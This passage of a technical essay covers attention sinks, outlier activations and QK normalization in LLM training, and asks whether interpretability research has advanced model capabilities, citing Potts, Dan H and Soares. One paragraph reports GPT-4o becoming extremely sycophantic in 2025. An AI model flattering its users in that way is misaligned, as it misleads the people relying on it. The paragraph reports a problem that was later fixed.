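Low-precision arithmetic is the best-known use, but sinks also matter for caching, which stores the key and value vectors of earlier tokens while a model writes. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so its cache holds 262,144 numbers per token. In 16-bit precision, the cache for a text of 4,096 tokens takes up about 2.1 gigabytes, and engineers therefore look for entries to discard. Shangwen Sun and colleagues list methods that choose what to discard but always keep the first tokens. Other cached tokens can also be stored in fewer bits, as long as rounding preserves the sink.

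A head that puts most of its attention on a sink can look safe to prune. Sandoval-Segura et al. (2026) call such heads "dormant", while Sok et al. (2026) call them "garbage" heads and use the sinks to decide what to prune. Pruning such heads risks removing useful ones. The head that matches direct objects to their verbs would seem mostly idle when averaged over all words, but it is right 86.8% of the time on direct objects. A pruning rule therefore has to check whether a head is idle on every kind of input.

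Kovaleva's result is also relevant to pruning. Earlier studies found that BERT was robust to the removal of many weights, and that even poorly chosen subsets of its heads and feed-forward blocks kept much of its accuracy. The outlier coordinates were an exception to this robustness that a test with random removals would almost never find.

### What they complicate for interpretability researchers

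Anyone who reads attention patterns to learn what a head does immediately encounters attention sinks. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, reports that fewer than half of the heads in a fine-tuned model had varied attention patterns, and that much of the model attended to special tokens and punctuation. Many studies leave the special tokens out. Clark and colleagues ignored the separator and classification tokens when they scored heads on grammar, and noted that this barely changed accuracy for most heads.

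Excluding these tokens can still mislead. Suppose a head puts 96% of its weight on the separator and 2.4%, 1.2% and 0.4% on three words. Dropping the separator and rescaling gives the words 60%, 30% and 10%, so the head appears to attend mainly to the first, although it adds almost nothing to the hidden state. According to the review, conclusions based only on attention between words don't seem warranted if attention to special tokens matters when the model runs.

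It describes one alternative, which multiplies each attention weight by the length of the value vector it applies to. If the separator's value vector has length 0.1 and the words' vectors have length 10, the separator contributes 0.096 and the first word 0.24. The word now ranks above the separator, but both contributions are tiny compared with the 10 that a head could add if it attended only to words. This measure still includes the sink and also shows that the head is idle.

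Researchers often measure the similarity of hidden states by the cosine between them, but outlier coordinates can make unrelated states look similar. Suppose two unrelated hidden states have 768 coordinates, of which 767 are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. If the remaining coordinate is 20 in both, the expected cosine is about 0.34 instead of 0, and at 40 it is about 0.68. In BERT, up to 95% of tokens had abnormally large values at the outlier coordinates. Ethayarajh reported in 2019 that BERT's vectors crowd into a narrow cone. Kovaleva and colleagues later found that the vectors became fairly evenly spread after they removed the outliers, and they think the outliers probably caused the crowding.

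Massive activations make the first token's hidden state point in almost the same direction for every input, so that token is useless for comparing prompts. Shi and colleagues saw this even in Qwen3-4B, which has no dedicated start token, so a shared embedding can't explain it. A researcher who represented each prompt by its first token would conclude that a maths problem and ordinary prose were nearly identical.

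A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few simpler features, has trouble with the same tokens. It learns by minimizing the squared difference between the original vector and its reconstruction. In Llama 2 7B the first token's hidden state has a length of about 2,970, while an ordinary token's is around 20, if its values follow a normal distribution with the measured median size. A 1% error on the first token then adds 30², or about 900, to the loss, while failing to reconstruct an ordinary token at all adds only 400. Without a correction, much of the autoencoder's training would go toward fitting a vector that is nearly constant. Rescaling every hidden state to the same length would prevent this. Leaving the first token out of the training data would too, but the features then couldn't describe the token that sink heads attend to.

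The privileged basis affects whether researchers should study single coordinates. Labelling coordinate 308 is a mistake if only arbitrary directions carry meaning. If training aligns features with coordinates, the label may be right for one model, but the two copies of BERT suggest it won't apply to another.

### From 8-bit inference to interpretability and back

The Anthropic post describes a case in which interpretability research drew on engineering work. Elhage and colleagues started from results and code that Tim Dettmers had released after his work on running models in 8 bits. They wrote that the obvious interpretability question was what the outliers represent, then investigated why the outliers line up with coordinates. Dettmers had suggested that outliers appear only inconsistently in small models, but the Anthropic team found them often enough at 200 million parameters to run experiments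 at that size. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein proposed the rounding hypothesis that the team tested.

In an example of the opposite direction, He and colleagues credit the Anthropic post's result on normalization in their paper on the Outlier Protected block. The post came from an interpretability group that had taken up a question from 8-bit inference, and Hernández-Cano's team later built on the block in its work on 8-bit training. He's team also obtained the normalization result in its own experiments, so the citation doesn't establish how much the post shaped the block.

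## Would teams have found the same fixes by trial and error?

Citations can show that a team knew about a finding, but they can't show whether the team would have reached the same fix without it. The difference a finding made, compared with what would have happened otherwise, is its counterfactual impact. Nobody can rerun the history of a field, so any estimate depends on indirect evidence. Four questions help:

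1. Did the fix exist before the diagnosis?
2. Did the team look inside the model before choosing the fix?
3. Had attempts without a diagnosis failed?
4. How much time or compute did the diagnosis save?

A diagnosis probably mattered a lot if the fix was new, the team based it on internal measurements, and fixes that were easier to try had already failed. Few cases meet all three conditions. Marin 32B is unusually well documented because its developers published their failed attempts as well as the one that worked.

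### The Marin 32B run

Marin, an open-model project that began at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, started training a 32-billion-parameter model in June 2025. By then the team had only one full-time research engineer, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), so it had little capacity to study instability for its own sake. It scaled up the recipe for its 8-billion-parameter model, a Llama 3-style transformer trained with AdamW, and processed about 33.5 million tokens per step.

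The loss spiked more often than at the smaller size but recovered quickly each time, and outside advisers disagreed about whether this was a problem. The Marin team logged the gradient norm and the update norm and based its early remedies on them. The gradient norm usually stayed near 0.2, and much higher values often came just before a spike, so the team lowered its clipping limit from 1.0 to 0.2 around step 56,400.

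When the spikes continued, the team turned to the update norm, which had jumped before every loss spike, as it had in CLIP models. From about step 72,200, it clipped any update whose norm was more than two standard deviations above the recent average. It also skipped steps that exceeded the same limit, a rule based on one from OLMo, another open-model project. These measures may have softened the spikes but didn't stop them. The team also accidentally left update clipping off for a few thousand steps between steps 74,000 and 80,000, which may have made the spikes worse.

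Around step 80,000 came what the Marin team called the "Bad Spike" in a separate report. The jump itself was small, but the loss settled at a higher level than before. The team then tried three more remedies:

- It skipped the step that caused the trouble.
- It rebuilt the optimizer's state, using update records from the last good checkpoint. Gradients calmed down for a few thousand steps, and then the spikes returned.
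- It replaced AdamW with Muon. The loss looked better at first, partly because the learning rate was still warming up, but later it began to climb. The team acknowledged that it hadn't tuned Muon properly.

Finally, the team switched to the Qwen3 architecture, which here kept the same layer sizes and added QK normalization. It loaded the weights from step 80,000, kept the optimizer state and raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped, then recovered within 6.5 billion tokens by one of the team's accounts and about 10 billion by the other. The spikes disappeared, and the team trained for another 80,000 steps, or 2.68 trillion tokens, before the final phase.

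The quick recovery is weak evidence for the fix, because ten billion tokens is only about 300 steps and the model caught up while its learning rate was still low. The long stretch without spikes is much better evidence. The team had no control run that raised the learning rate again without adding QK normalization, and chance can affect whether a run diverges. Zhang and colleagues show four runs that differed only in random seed, and two of them diverged. But luck is an unlikely explanation for 80,000 steps without spikes in a run that had spiked so often before.

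After fixes aimed at the optimizer failed, the Marin team inferred that the fault lay in the attention blocks. It chose QK normalization because the OLMo team and Google DeepMind, among others, had reported that it gave large models more headroom against spikes, not because the Marin team had seen attention logits grow. Marin's two reports cover the loss, gradient norm and update norm, but give no measurements of attention logits.

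Marin had chosen those remedies based on its own diagnostics. The update norm did jump, but the jumps came late in the chain of events, so limiting them did not address the earlier steps. Marin therefore made good use of a diagnosis that other teams had made years earlier.

The team wrote, "We knew QK Norm was a good idea," but it had not thought the method necessary. Its 8-billion-parameter model and trial runs at 22 and 70 billion parameters had trained smoothly without it. The team also noted that Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without QK normalization, so better hyperparameters might have been enough.

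The delay wasted little compute. The team estimates that it discarded about 20 billion tokens in diagnostic restarts. The roughly 2,000 steps it lists for that phase would come to 67 billion, which is still only about 1% of the 6.4 trillion tokens used to train the final model. But the run had already used 2.68 trillion tokens, 42% of that total, and the team might have lost all of that training without a known fix that could start from the existing weights.

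### OLMo 2 and its paired change

The OLMo work that Marin relied on doesn't isolate the effect of QK normalization. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. While training the previous version, the team saw sudden spikes in the loss and more frequent spikes in the gradient norm, which also grew slowly over the run. They concluded that these problems together would make larger models diverge.

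To compare fixes, the OLMo team defined a spike score as the percentage of values at least seven standard deviations from the average of the last 1,000. It then tested changes to the data, starting weights, architecture and optimizer.

| Change | Spike score before | Spike score after |
|---|---|---|
| Same starting-weight scale in every layer | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| No weight decay on embeddings | 0.16 | 0.092 |
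| QK normalization, and normalizing each block's output instead of its input | 0.108 | 0.069 |

The rows can't be used to rank the changes because their baselines differ. In the starting-weight test, for example, the team shortened the warm-up so that spikes would appear quickly. A score of 0.108 means roughly one outlying step in 930, and 0.069 means one in 1,450.

The last row combines two changes. The team found that neither gave good results alone, but published a score only for the pair. Raschka, who writes guides to model architectures, calls this the best ablation available but points out that it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

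*Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), a study of 26 comparable models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, gives a partial explanation. Models that normalize block outputs are more sensitive to the unstable gradients that large attention logits cause, and without QK normalization they can diverge. This explains why output normalization needs QK normalization, but not why QK normalization did poorly by itself in the OLMo tests even though adding it alone appears to have rescued Marin.

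Some of the OLMo team's other fixes came from looking inside the model or at its data. Weight decay was shrinking the embeddings, and the gradient norm rose as they got smaller. Takase and colleagues had explained why small embeddings produce large gradients in early layers. The OLMo team tried their remedies but found that they changed the speed of convergence, so it turned off weight decay for the embeddings instead. The team also inspected the batches in which spikes occurred and found many long, repeated sequences of tokens. Removing these sequences eliminated many of the spikes but didn't affect the slow growth of the gradient norm.

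For QK normalization itself, the team credits the Google paper on the 22-billion-parameter vision model, which reported the runaway attention logits.

### Trinity Large and the ready-made recipe

By 2026, a team could build most of these fixes in from the start. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses 13 billion. Arcee AI built it with Prime Intellect and DatologyAI. The developers trained it with Muon on 17 trillion tokens and report no loss spikes. Two smaller versions, with 6 billion and 26 billion parameters, also finished training on 10 trillion tokens each without a spike.

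Time and compute were limited, so the team made stability a main design goal. It chose QK normalization because other teams had found that logits grow more with Muon than with AdamW, and because the developers of GLM-4.5 had reported that the method kept the largest logits in a stable range for a whole run. It added gated attention partly because Qiu and colleagues had seen fewer loss spikes with it. It also normalized both the input and the output of each block, and started the output gain at one over the square root of the number of layers, or about 0.13 for Trinity Large.

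The clean record is impressive, but the team used all these measures together and didn't remove them one at a time, so it's unclear which of them, if any, prevented spikes.

The team did have to solve one problem itself, an unstable router in early runs of the largest model. A common balancing method gives every expert a bias and raises or lowers it by a fixed amount at each training step, depending on whether the expert gets too few or too many tokens. Because the amount is fixed, the bias keeps jumping back and forth around its ideal value. Sirovatka and colleagues suspected that this jitter grows with the number of experts. They made each adjustment depend on how far an expert's load was from the average, capped its size, and averaged the adjustments over time. The two smaller models had trained well with the fixed-amount method, so small runs hadn't revealed the problem.

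The team also suspected that long documents made consecutive batches too similar, and wrote a data loader that mixes many documents at once. In a small test, the kurtosis of the gradient norm fell from 187 to 14.6. They added the loader to Trinity Large only for the last phase of training, about 15% of the tokens, so it can't explain the absence of spikes earlier in training.

### Four earlier fixes under the same questions

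| Case | Did the fix already exist? | Did the team look inside first? | What happened without a diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK normalization in the 22-billion-parameter vision model | Yes, in a 2020 paper on translation | Yes, at attention logits | Lower learning rates worked but slowed training |
| Smaller ε in Adam | Yes, as an ordinary setting | Yes, at gradient size | Other teams could find it with a sweep |
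| Gated attention | Yes, in several forms | Only in part | A search over more than 30 variants found the best gate |
| Smooth-SwiGLU for FP8 training | No | Yes, at the largest activations | Plain FP8 failed after about 200 billion tokens |

Of the fixes for divergence, the one used in the vision model is the least likely to have been found by trial and error, because only the measurement of the logits gave engineers a reason to try a technique from machine translation in a failing large model. Without that fix, the Google team could still have avoided total failure by lowering the learning rate.

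Teams would probably have found the ε fix by trial and error more easily than the others. Wortsman and colleagues noticed that gradients were shrinking towards ε, but an engineer could also have tried smaller values without knowing why they help, and a sweep over one number is quick. When the OLMo team reduced ε from 10⁻⁵, a default in some popular training software, to 10⁻⁸, the default in PyTorch, the gradient norm settled sooner and the loss fell faster.

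The Qwen team found gated attention mostly by trial and error, and used attention sinks and massive activations mainly to explain the results. Earlier research on sinks may have helped the team recognize why a gate that could close worked better, but the measured improvement in perplexity would have been reason enough to choose the same gate.

Diagnosis probably saved the most compute in FP8 training. Logging the largest activation in each layer led Fishman and colleagues to the faulty multiplication using one failing run. They could instead have searched for it by putting one kind of weight matrix at a time back into 16 bits. A Llama layer has seven such matrices, so if each test had to run past 200 billion tokens, seven tests would use 1.4 trillion, or 70% of the planned 2-trillion-token run. Starting each test from a checkpoint saved just before the failure would take much less compute.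 Finer scales like DeepSeek's would also have avoided the search, since they need no diagnosis.

### What is stability worth?

Public reports allow a rough estimate of how many training steps restarts waste. On the 375-billion-parameter run, the *K2-Horizon* engineers rolled back 40 times, 35 of them after a spike. Each rollback discarded more than 250 steps. The deepest discarded 4,217 steps in the first phase and 3,761 in the second. In total, the rollbacks therefore discarded between about 17,500 and 164,000 steps, or 4% to 36% of the 450,000 steps in the final run. This total excludes restarts from the latest checkpoint, which lose up to 250 steps each.

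Other runs lost less. According to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on changing the batch size during training, Google's engineers saw roughly 20 spikes while training PaLM and each time went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike. They lost about 2,000 steps this way, plus any completed after each spike. The engineers behind OPT, an early open model from Meta, lowered the learning rate before restarting, which slows learning for the rest of the run, a less visible setback than lost steps.

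The value of a higher learning rate is harder to judge. In *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space*, a learning rate low enough to prevent spikes slowed convergence and left a higher final loss. But the OLMo team, with its stabilizing changes in place, trained a 7-billion-parameter model at learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0006, 0.0009 and 0.0012, and all four versions had about the same training loss once the rate had decayed to zero. After 2 trillion tokens, models trained at the two lowest rates scored 73.8 and 73.9 on a set of benchmarks. At 0.003, the loss spiked during warm-up and didn't fully recover. The stabilizing changes widened the range of safe learning rates, but raising the rate within that range made little difference.

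Lower precision offers a more predictable gain. Fishman's team increased throughput by 34% with Smooth-SwiGLU, so the same run would take about a quarter less time. That saving is larger than the minimum time lost to the K2-Horizon rollbacks, and it applies to every step, whether or not the run would have had trouble.

The greatest benefit is probably protection against losing a run, as Marin nearly did. That protection helps only if a run would otherwise fail, and teams can't know that beforehand.

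Fixes also have drawbacks. *Cracks in the Foundation* confirms earlier findings that QK normalization can limit how well a model handles long texts. Raschka notes that Cohere left it out of its Tiny Aya model for this reason.

### The case for search

The strongest evidence that teams would have found the fixes by trial and error is that they solved the same problem in several ways. Google capped the logits in Gemma 2, Moonshot AI rescaled the weights in Kimi K2, and others normalized queries and keys. Normalization is also one of the first things engineers try, and a transformer has a limited number of places to apply it, so someone would probably have tried it on queries and keys in a large language model.

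Trial and error sometimes works. The chemistry team varied the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and data order, and found that weight decay only delayed the spikes. Based on its ablations, the team switched to pre-norm and shortened the memory of Adam's running average of squared gradients, which prevented the spikes.

But trial and error needs a hypothesis about what to change and a test that reveals the difference. Loss in ordinary small runs is a poor test for QK normalization. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) compares matched models of several sizes trained with and without it.

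| Parameters | Training loss, ordinary attention | Training loss, QK normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 190 million | 3.86 | 3.78 |
| 370 million | 3.19 | 3.17 |
| 760 million | 2.79 | 2.79 |
| 1 billion | 2.69 | 2.70 |
| 7 billion | 2.25 | 2.24 |

The vision team and Marin found that they needed QK normalization at larger sizes, but a team that extrapolated from these losses would conclude that it matters less as models grow. The method also appears to discard useful information. When Tao and colleagues swapped key lengths between tokens in a 190-million-parameter model with ordinary attention, the loss rose by 0.188. With QK normalization, it rose by only 0.00012, because the lengths no longer mattered.

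Testing one change at a time would also have misled the OLMo team, since neither half of its paired change worked alone. The team adopted eight changes, which form 28 possible pairs, and each pair would need several runs because divergence is partly random. If half of all runs diverge, as in the example from Zhang and colleagues, a single run with a useless change will still be clean half the time. Five clean runs in a row would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, but testing all 28 pairs five times would take 140 runs.

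Short runs can also rank settings wrongly. Of the OLMo team's two lowest learning rates, the higher one gave a better loss until well past 200 billion tokens, after which the lower one did better. Two teams can also get different answers about the same component. The OLMo team saw no difference when it switched from a normalization step without learned gains to RMSNorm, but Chen and colleagues found that adding learned gains to RMSNorm greatly reduced fast loss spikes across five pairs of runs with matched seeds.

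Researchers can run these searches with less compute by provoking the failure in a small model. Wortsman and colleagues did this by raising the learning rate, and the OLMo team by shortening the warm-up. To design such a test, researchers need a theory of what triggers the instability. They also need a measure such as the largest logit or the spike score, because the final loss may not show a difference between candidate fixes.

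Other teams then learn of the diagnosis without measuring anything themselves. The Gemma 3 and Qwen3 technical reports, quoted in a blog post by Mukherjee, both cite the 22-billion-parameter vision model as a reason for adopting QK normalization. None of the five leading open model families in an earlier survey of transformer designs used the method when the survey appeared. By the time of Mukherjee's post, four did, and the fifth, DeepSeek, normalized compressed versions of its queries and keys.

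Without the logit measurements, QK normalization would probably have reached large language models later, after someone tested many normalization layers or happened to save a failing run with it. The delay could have been a year or more, since the method didn't become standard in the more than two years between the translation paper and the vision paper. In the meantime, teams would have trained at lower learning rates and rolled back to earlier checkpoints more often.

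## Does watching activation statistics count as interpretability?

Google's logit measurements gave engineers a reason to try QK normalization, but whether interpretability research deserves credit for that depends on how one defines interpretability. Some researchers use the word for any careful study of a network's internals, while others reserve it for work that reconstructs how a network arrives at its outputs. People who agree on the facts of the failed vision run can therefore still disagree about whether interpretability has made models stronger.

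### Potts and Dan H on the track record

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) is the clearest defence of the wide reading. Christopher Potts of Stanford wrote the essay for a meeting that Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire organized on the next five years of the field. He was answering colleagues who say that interpretability hasn't led to better models.

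He gives some specific counterexamples. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a new attribution method, which shows what a network's output depends on, and used it to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. The discovery of induction heads led to better state-space models, and the discovery of register tokens improved vision transformers.

Potts claims more broadly that all major innovations derive from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. He cites the long study of outlier values and attention sinks, which he credits with "numerous fundamental improvements". He grants that such analysis may be ad hoc and rely on intuition, unlike the structured methods most prominent in the field, but says "it is still interpretability work". He thinks sceptics define interpretability too narrowly if they exclude the work of turning analysis into an improvement.

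Dan H makes the opposite claim in *All of Dan H's Comments + Replies*, a page of his comments on the forum LessWrong. He is almost certainly Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, because other users there address him as its head. He made the claim under a post from 26 May 2023, after another user had argued that successful interpretability tools are also debugging tools, and so would speed up work on capabilities. Dan H asked for one example of a substantial state-of-the-art advance that transparency, his word for interpretability, had decisively influenced. He wrote that the track record so far showed "pretty much zero capabilities externalities", meaning that interpretability had almost no side effect on how capable models became.

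The other user offered Hyena Hierarchy, a replacement for attention that might handle much longer texts, on the condition that it delivered what its paper promised. That paper cites Anthropic's study of induction heads. Neither user mentioned attention logits, although Google had published its account of the vision model a few months earlier. They probably didn't think of a training team's logs as transparency research.

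Dan H wants to settle such questions by measurement, because he considers common sense an unreliable guide to deep learning. He proposes measuring both general capabilities and safety, then checking which of them a method improves. On another forum, he wrote that transparency research hadn't affected general capabilities so far, which he took as evidence that it helps safety in particular.

The test would catch the Qwen team's gate, which raised benchmark scores. It could easily miss QK normalization, which barely changes the loss of models that train well without it. A method can therefore seem to make no difference at one model size and still determine whether a team can train the next size up.

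Potts uses a stricter standard when he discusses safety. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. By his account, people noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, found its causes by "free-form analysis", and fixed it through post-training and the system prompt. He doesn't count this as a success for interpretability, because as far as the public knows nobody traced the problem to particular weights or activations.

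Informal analysis therefore counts as interpretability when it concerns attention sinks but not when it concerns sycophancy. These judgements are consistent if interpretability requires looking inside the model. But then Potts can't also count every analysis of how networks "learn and behave", since a team can study behaviour from loss curves and test scores alone.

### The worry behind the count

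Spillover matters to these writers because many of them think that stronger models bring serious risks sooner. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, a spring 2023 forum post, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supports interpretability research but doubts that all of it should stay public forever. He guesses that the field is not yet close to insights that would significantly improve models, and that secrecy would hinder its growth. But if the field ever understands models well enough to make a real difference to safety, he expects it to find serious capability gains first. By then, he would like researchers to share results only within a network of people committed to not using them to advance the capability frontier.

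Soares thinks keeping blatant capabilities research secret is far more urgent. In *Request*, the post Dan H commented on, Soares asks people to stop advancing the frontier directly and for its own sake, but he exempts alignment researchers who sometimes advance it as a side effect. By that distinction, the work on the 22-billion-parameter vision model is capabilities research, even though the team looked closely at attention logits, because the purpose was to build a larger model.

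One commenter on the interpretability post argued that interpretability is partly a matter of building software tools, which improve when thousands of people use them and complain about them. The commenter would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then easily look inside their models.

A different commenter had seen only two papers in which interpretability led to advances in language models, both from one lab, and thought most progress came from tinkering with architectures. But as models grow, each experiment costs more, and researchers may turn to interpretability for ideas. Work on training instability partly fits this prediction. Large runs are expensive to repeat, which made measurements from inside them more valuable, but small-scale proxies made tinkering affordable again.

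Alignment researchers also discussed a compromise that spring, in which authors would first show work that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people and publish the rest widely. Some interpretability researchers answered that which project someone chooses matters more than who sees the results, and that a newcomer's first paper is very unlikely to speed anything up.

An argument from the same discussion weakens Dan H's inference. If a method's value for capabilities and its value for safety both grow with how much it reveals, the absence of spillover in the record up to 2023 could mean that the two kinds of value are separate, or equally that the methods don't reveal much yet.

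### Three definitions

Much of the same confusion surrounds the word "mechanistic", for which Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four uses in interpretability research. They attribute the ambiguity to a divide between language researchers who had long studied model internals and a newer, separate community. The narrow technical use covers research that seeks to understand networks through causal mechanisms in their components, and the broad technical use covers any research that describes a model's internals. The narrow cultural use covers whatever the newer community produces, and the broad cultural use covers the whole field of interpretability (Wiegreffe 2024, talk slides).

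Three definitions of interpretability are enough to sort the work on training stability:

- **Measurement:** any research that measures a model's internals.
- **Mechanism:** analysis that explains how some part of the model produces an effect.
- **Purpose:** work by people who aim to understand models or make them safe.

The measurement definition is close to the broad technical use, but taken literally it includes too much. Even Adam's running averages would count, so almost every modern training run would be interpretability research. Requiring that somebody learn something about the model from the measurement would exclude Adam but still include the work of Marin's engineers, who read the update norm and drew conclusions from it.

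The mechanism definition follows the narrow technical use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), a position paper, likewise defines the field partly by its aim of explaining models' behaviour through the underlying causal mechanisms. Whether an explanation of why the loss diverged fits this definition depends on what counts as behaviour. Such an explanation describes a causal mechanism in the training process, not how the trained network predicts the next word, so a strict reader would exclude it, though a more generous one would include it.

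Under the purpose definition, the same calculation may or may not count as interpretability, depending on why people did it. Clark and colleagues' use of attention entropy on BERT counts, for example, but Zhai and colleagues' use of the same formula to monitor training doesn't.

The purpose and cultural definitions also differ on whether the studies of no-op heads and outlier dimensions in BERT count. These studies aimed to understand a model, so they meet the purpose definition, but the narrow cultural definition would exclude them because they came from language researchers outside the newer community.

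Defining interpretability by its usefulness would be simpler, but it would make the case for interpretability impossible to test. According to the forum post *EIS II*, a practical approach should produce insights that help people design, develop or deploy models, and anything that helps with this is "fair game". That is a reasonable guide for choosing projects. But if a finding counts as interpretability because it improved a model, then every improvement from looking inside a model automatically supports the case for interpretability.

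### Five cases

The table applies the three definitions to five findings. Its last column shows whether a remedy tied to the finding has been used in a released large language model. "No known case" means none of the published work discussed in earlier sections documents such use.

| Finding | Measurement | Mechanism | Purpose | Remedy in a released large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest attention logit | Yes | Partly | No | Yes, QK normalization in Qwen3 and Gemma 3 |
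| Attention entropy | Yes | Disputed | No | No known case |
| Amplifier behind massive activations | Yes | Yes | Yes | No known case |
| Privileged basis | Yes | Partly | Yes | No known case |
| Gated attention | Yes, in the analysis | Partly | No | Yes, in Qwen3-Next and Trinity Large |

The amplifier is the clearest case of interpretability, since Shangwen Sun and colleagues derived the function the block computes. They aimed to explain massive activations and attention sinks, but they also pointed to practical uses.

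The attention-logit work comes close to that standard. Wortsman and colleagues forced the logits up and saw the loss get worse, the kind of intervention a causal claim needs. The entry is "partly" because they explained a training failure, and because they did not explain why large logits lead to divergence in some runs but not others.

Attention entropy is harder to classify, because Zhai and colleagues left open whether its collapse causes instability. The mechanism definition of interpretability excludes measurements that are useful before anyone knows what they mean.

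Elhage and colleagues arrived at Adam as the cause of the privileged basis by ruling out other explanations, but they did not explain how Adam aligns features with coordinates. Their purpose was clearly interpretability, since the team worked on it at Anthropic.

Gated attention is an architectural design, so only the analysis of it can count as interpretability. That analysis linked the gate to weaker attention sinks, but the Qwen team found the best version through a broad search, and weaker sinks explain only part of the gate's benefit.

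### What happens to the count

If interpretability is defined by measurement, all five findings count, and two of them have remedies in released models. If it is defined by purpose, two findings count, and neither has a remedy in a released model. If it is defined by mechanism, the result depends on how strictly the definition is applied. Only the amplifier fully meets it, and that finding has no remedy in a released model. Including the findings that only partly meet it brings the count to four, including both that have remedies.

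The two successes came from teams at Google and Alibaba that wanted larger or better models. Anyone who uses the measurement definition to show that interpretability has practical benefits is therefore mostly counting the work of engineers. A team that logs attention logits in order to train a larger model gets the benefit it was after, so the gain isn't spillover. We can use the measurement definition to judge how useful internal diagnostics are, but we need the purpose definition to estimate how much spillover there has been.

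A narrower version of the purpose definition requires researchers to aim at safety, not just understanding. None of these five would count under it, since none of the teams gave safety as the reason for its work.

The answer also depends on which cases are included. Mingjie Sun's study of massive activations set out to understand models, so including it would add a third finding under the purpose definition. But the Qwen team mainly used that finding to reject an explanation of instability, which is useful but hard to count as a gain. The privileged-basis post played a similarly indirect role, in that the papers that proposed later remedies cite it.

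Potts's example of induction heads comes from outside training stability. Anthropic's researchers studied them to understand how transformers work, and the discovery contributed to new state-space designs. The example meets the purpose definition and is the best candidate for spillover that either side offers. But it doesn't meet Dan H's request, since most major language models still use attention.

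Interpretability in the narrow sense had only a small influence in these five cases, more through citations and ideas than through adopted fixes. The cases were picked for a report on training stability, so they can't represent the whole field. They leave out work on steering models, for example, where Potts also sees a gain.

### How much of the dispute is about facts?

One way to answer this is to set aside the word "interpretability" and ask whether anyone has improved large models by measuring what goes on inside them. Potts says yes, and the logit measurements and the gate support him. Dan H's comment doesn't contradict this, because he was asking about a field of research, not a practice of training teams.

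Potts and Dan H disagree about whether research meant to explain models, or to make them safe, has decisively changed a state-of-the-art model. This is a disagreement about facts, but over few examples. The 2013 image classifier comes closest to what Dan H asked for, because in Potts's account the same two people did the analysis and found the better model. However, it is ten years older than Dan H's comment and has nothing to do with language models, and the users in that exchange didn't bring it up. For induction heads, the disagreement is mostly about the standard of proof. Potts counts a discovery that led to better designs, while Dan H asked for a decisive influence on an advance at the frontier.

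Part of the gap between Dan H and Potts is due to timing. When Dan H wrote in May 2023, nobody had yet named attention sinks or massive activations, and the Qwen team's gate came two years later. Potts could point to a body of work on attention that barely existed then. But most of that later work was done by people who wanted more efficient inference or better training, so a sceptic with Dan H's definition could repeat the claim in 2025 with only small changes.

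The argument about past work is therefore largely about definitions, though no definition can settle whether a fix would have arrived without its diagnosis. Soares expects capability gains to arrive as interpretability gets better, and one of his commenters expects rising costs to push engineers towards it. These predictions could turn out to be wrong, whatever anyone calls the research.

The definitions may also be getting harder to apply. Usage is widening. For example, posters at a 2026 workshop on mechanistic interpretability covered linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property off a model's activations and need not explain any mechanism. Potts urges the field to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement, collect more concrete examples of making models better, and diversify away from AI safety. If interpretability teams follow this advice, more of them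 will study a model's internals both to understand the model and to improve it. By Soares's distinction, a paper written mainly to improve a model would be capabilities research, but Potts would still call it interpretability.
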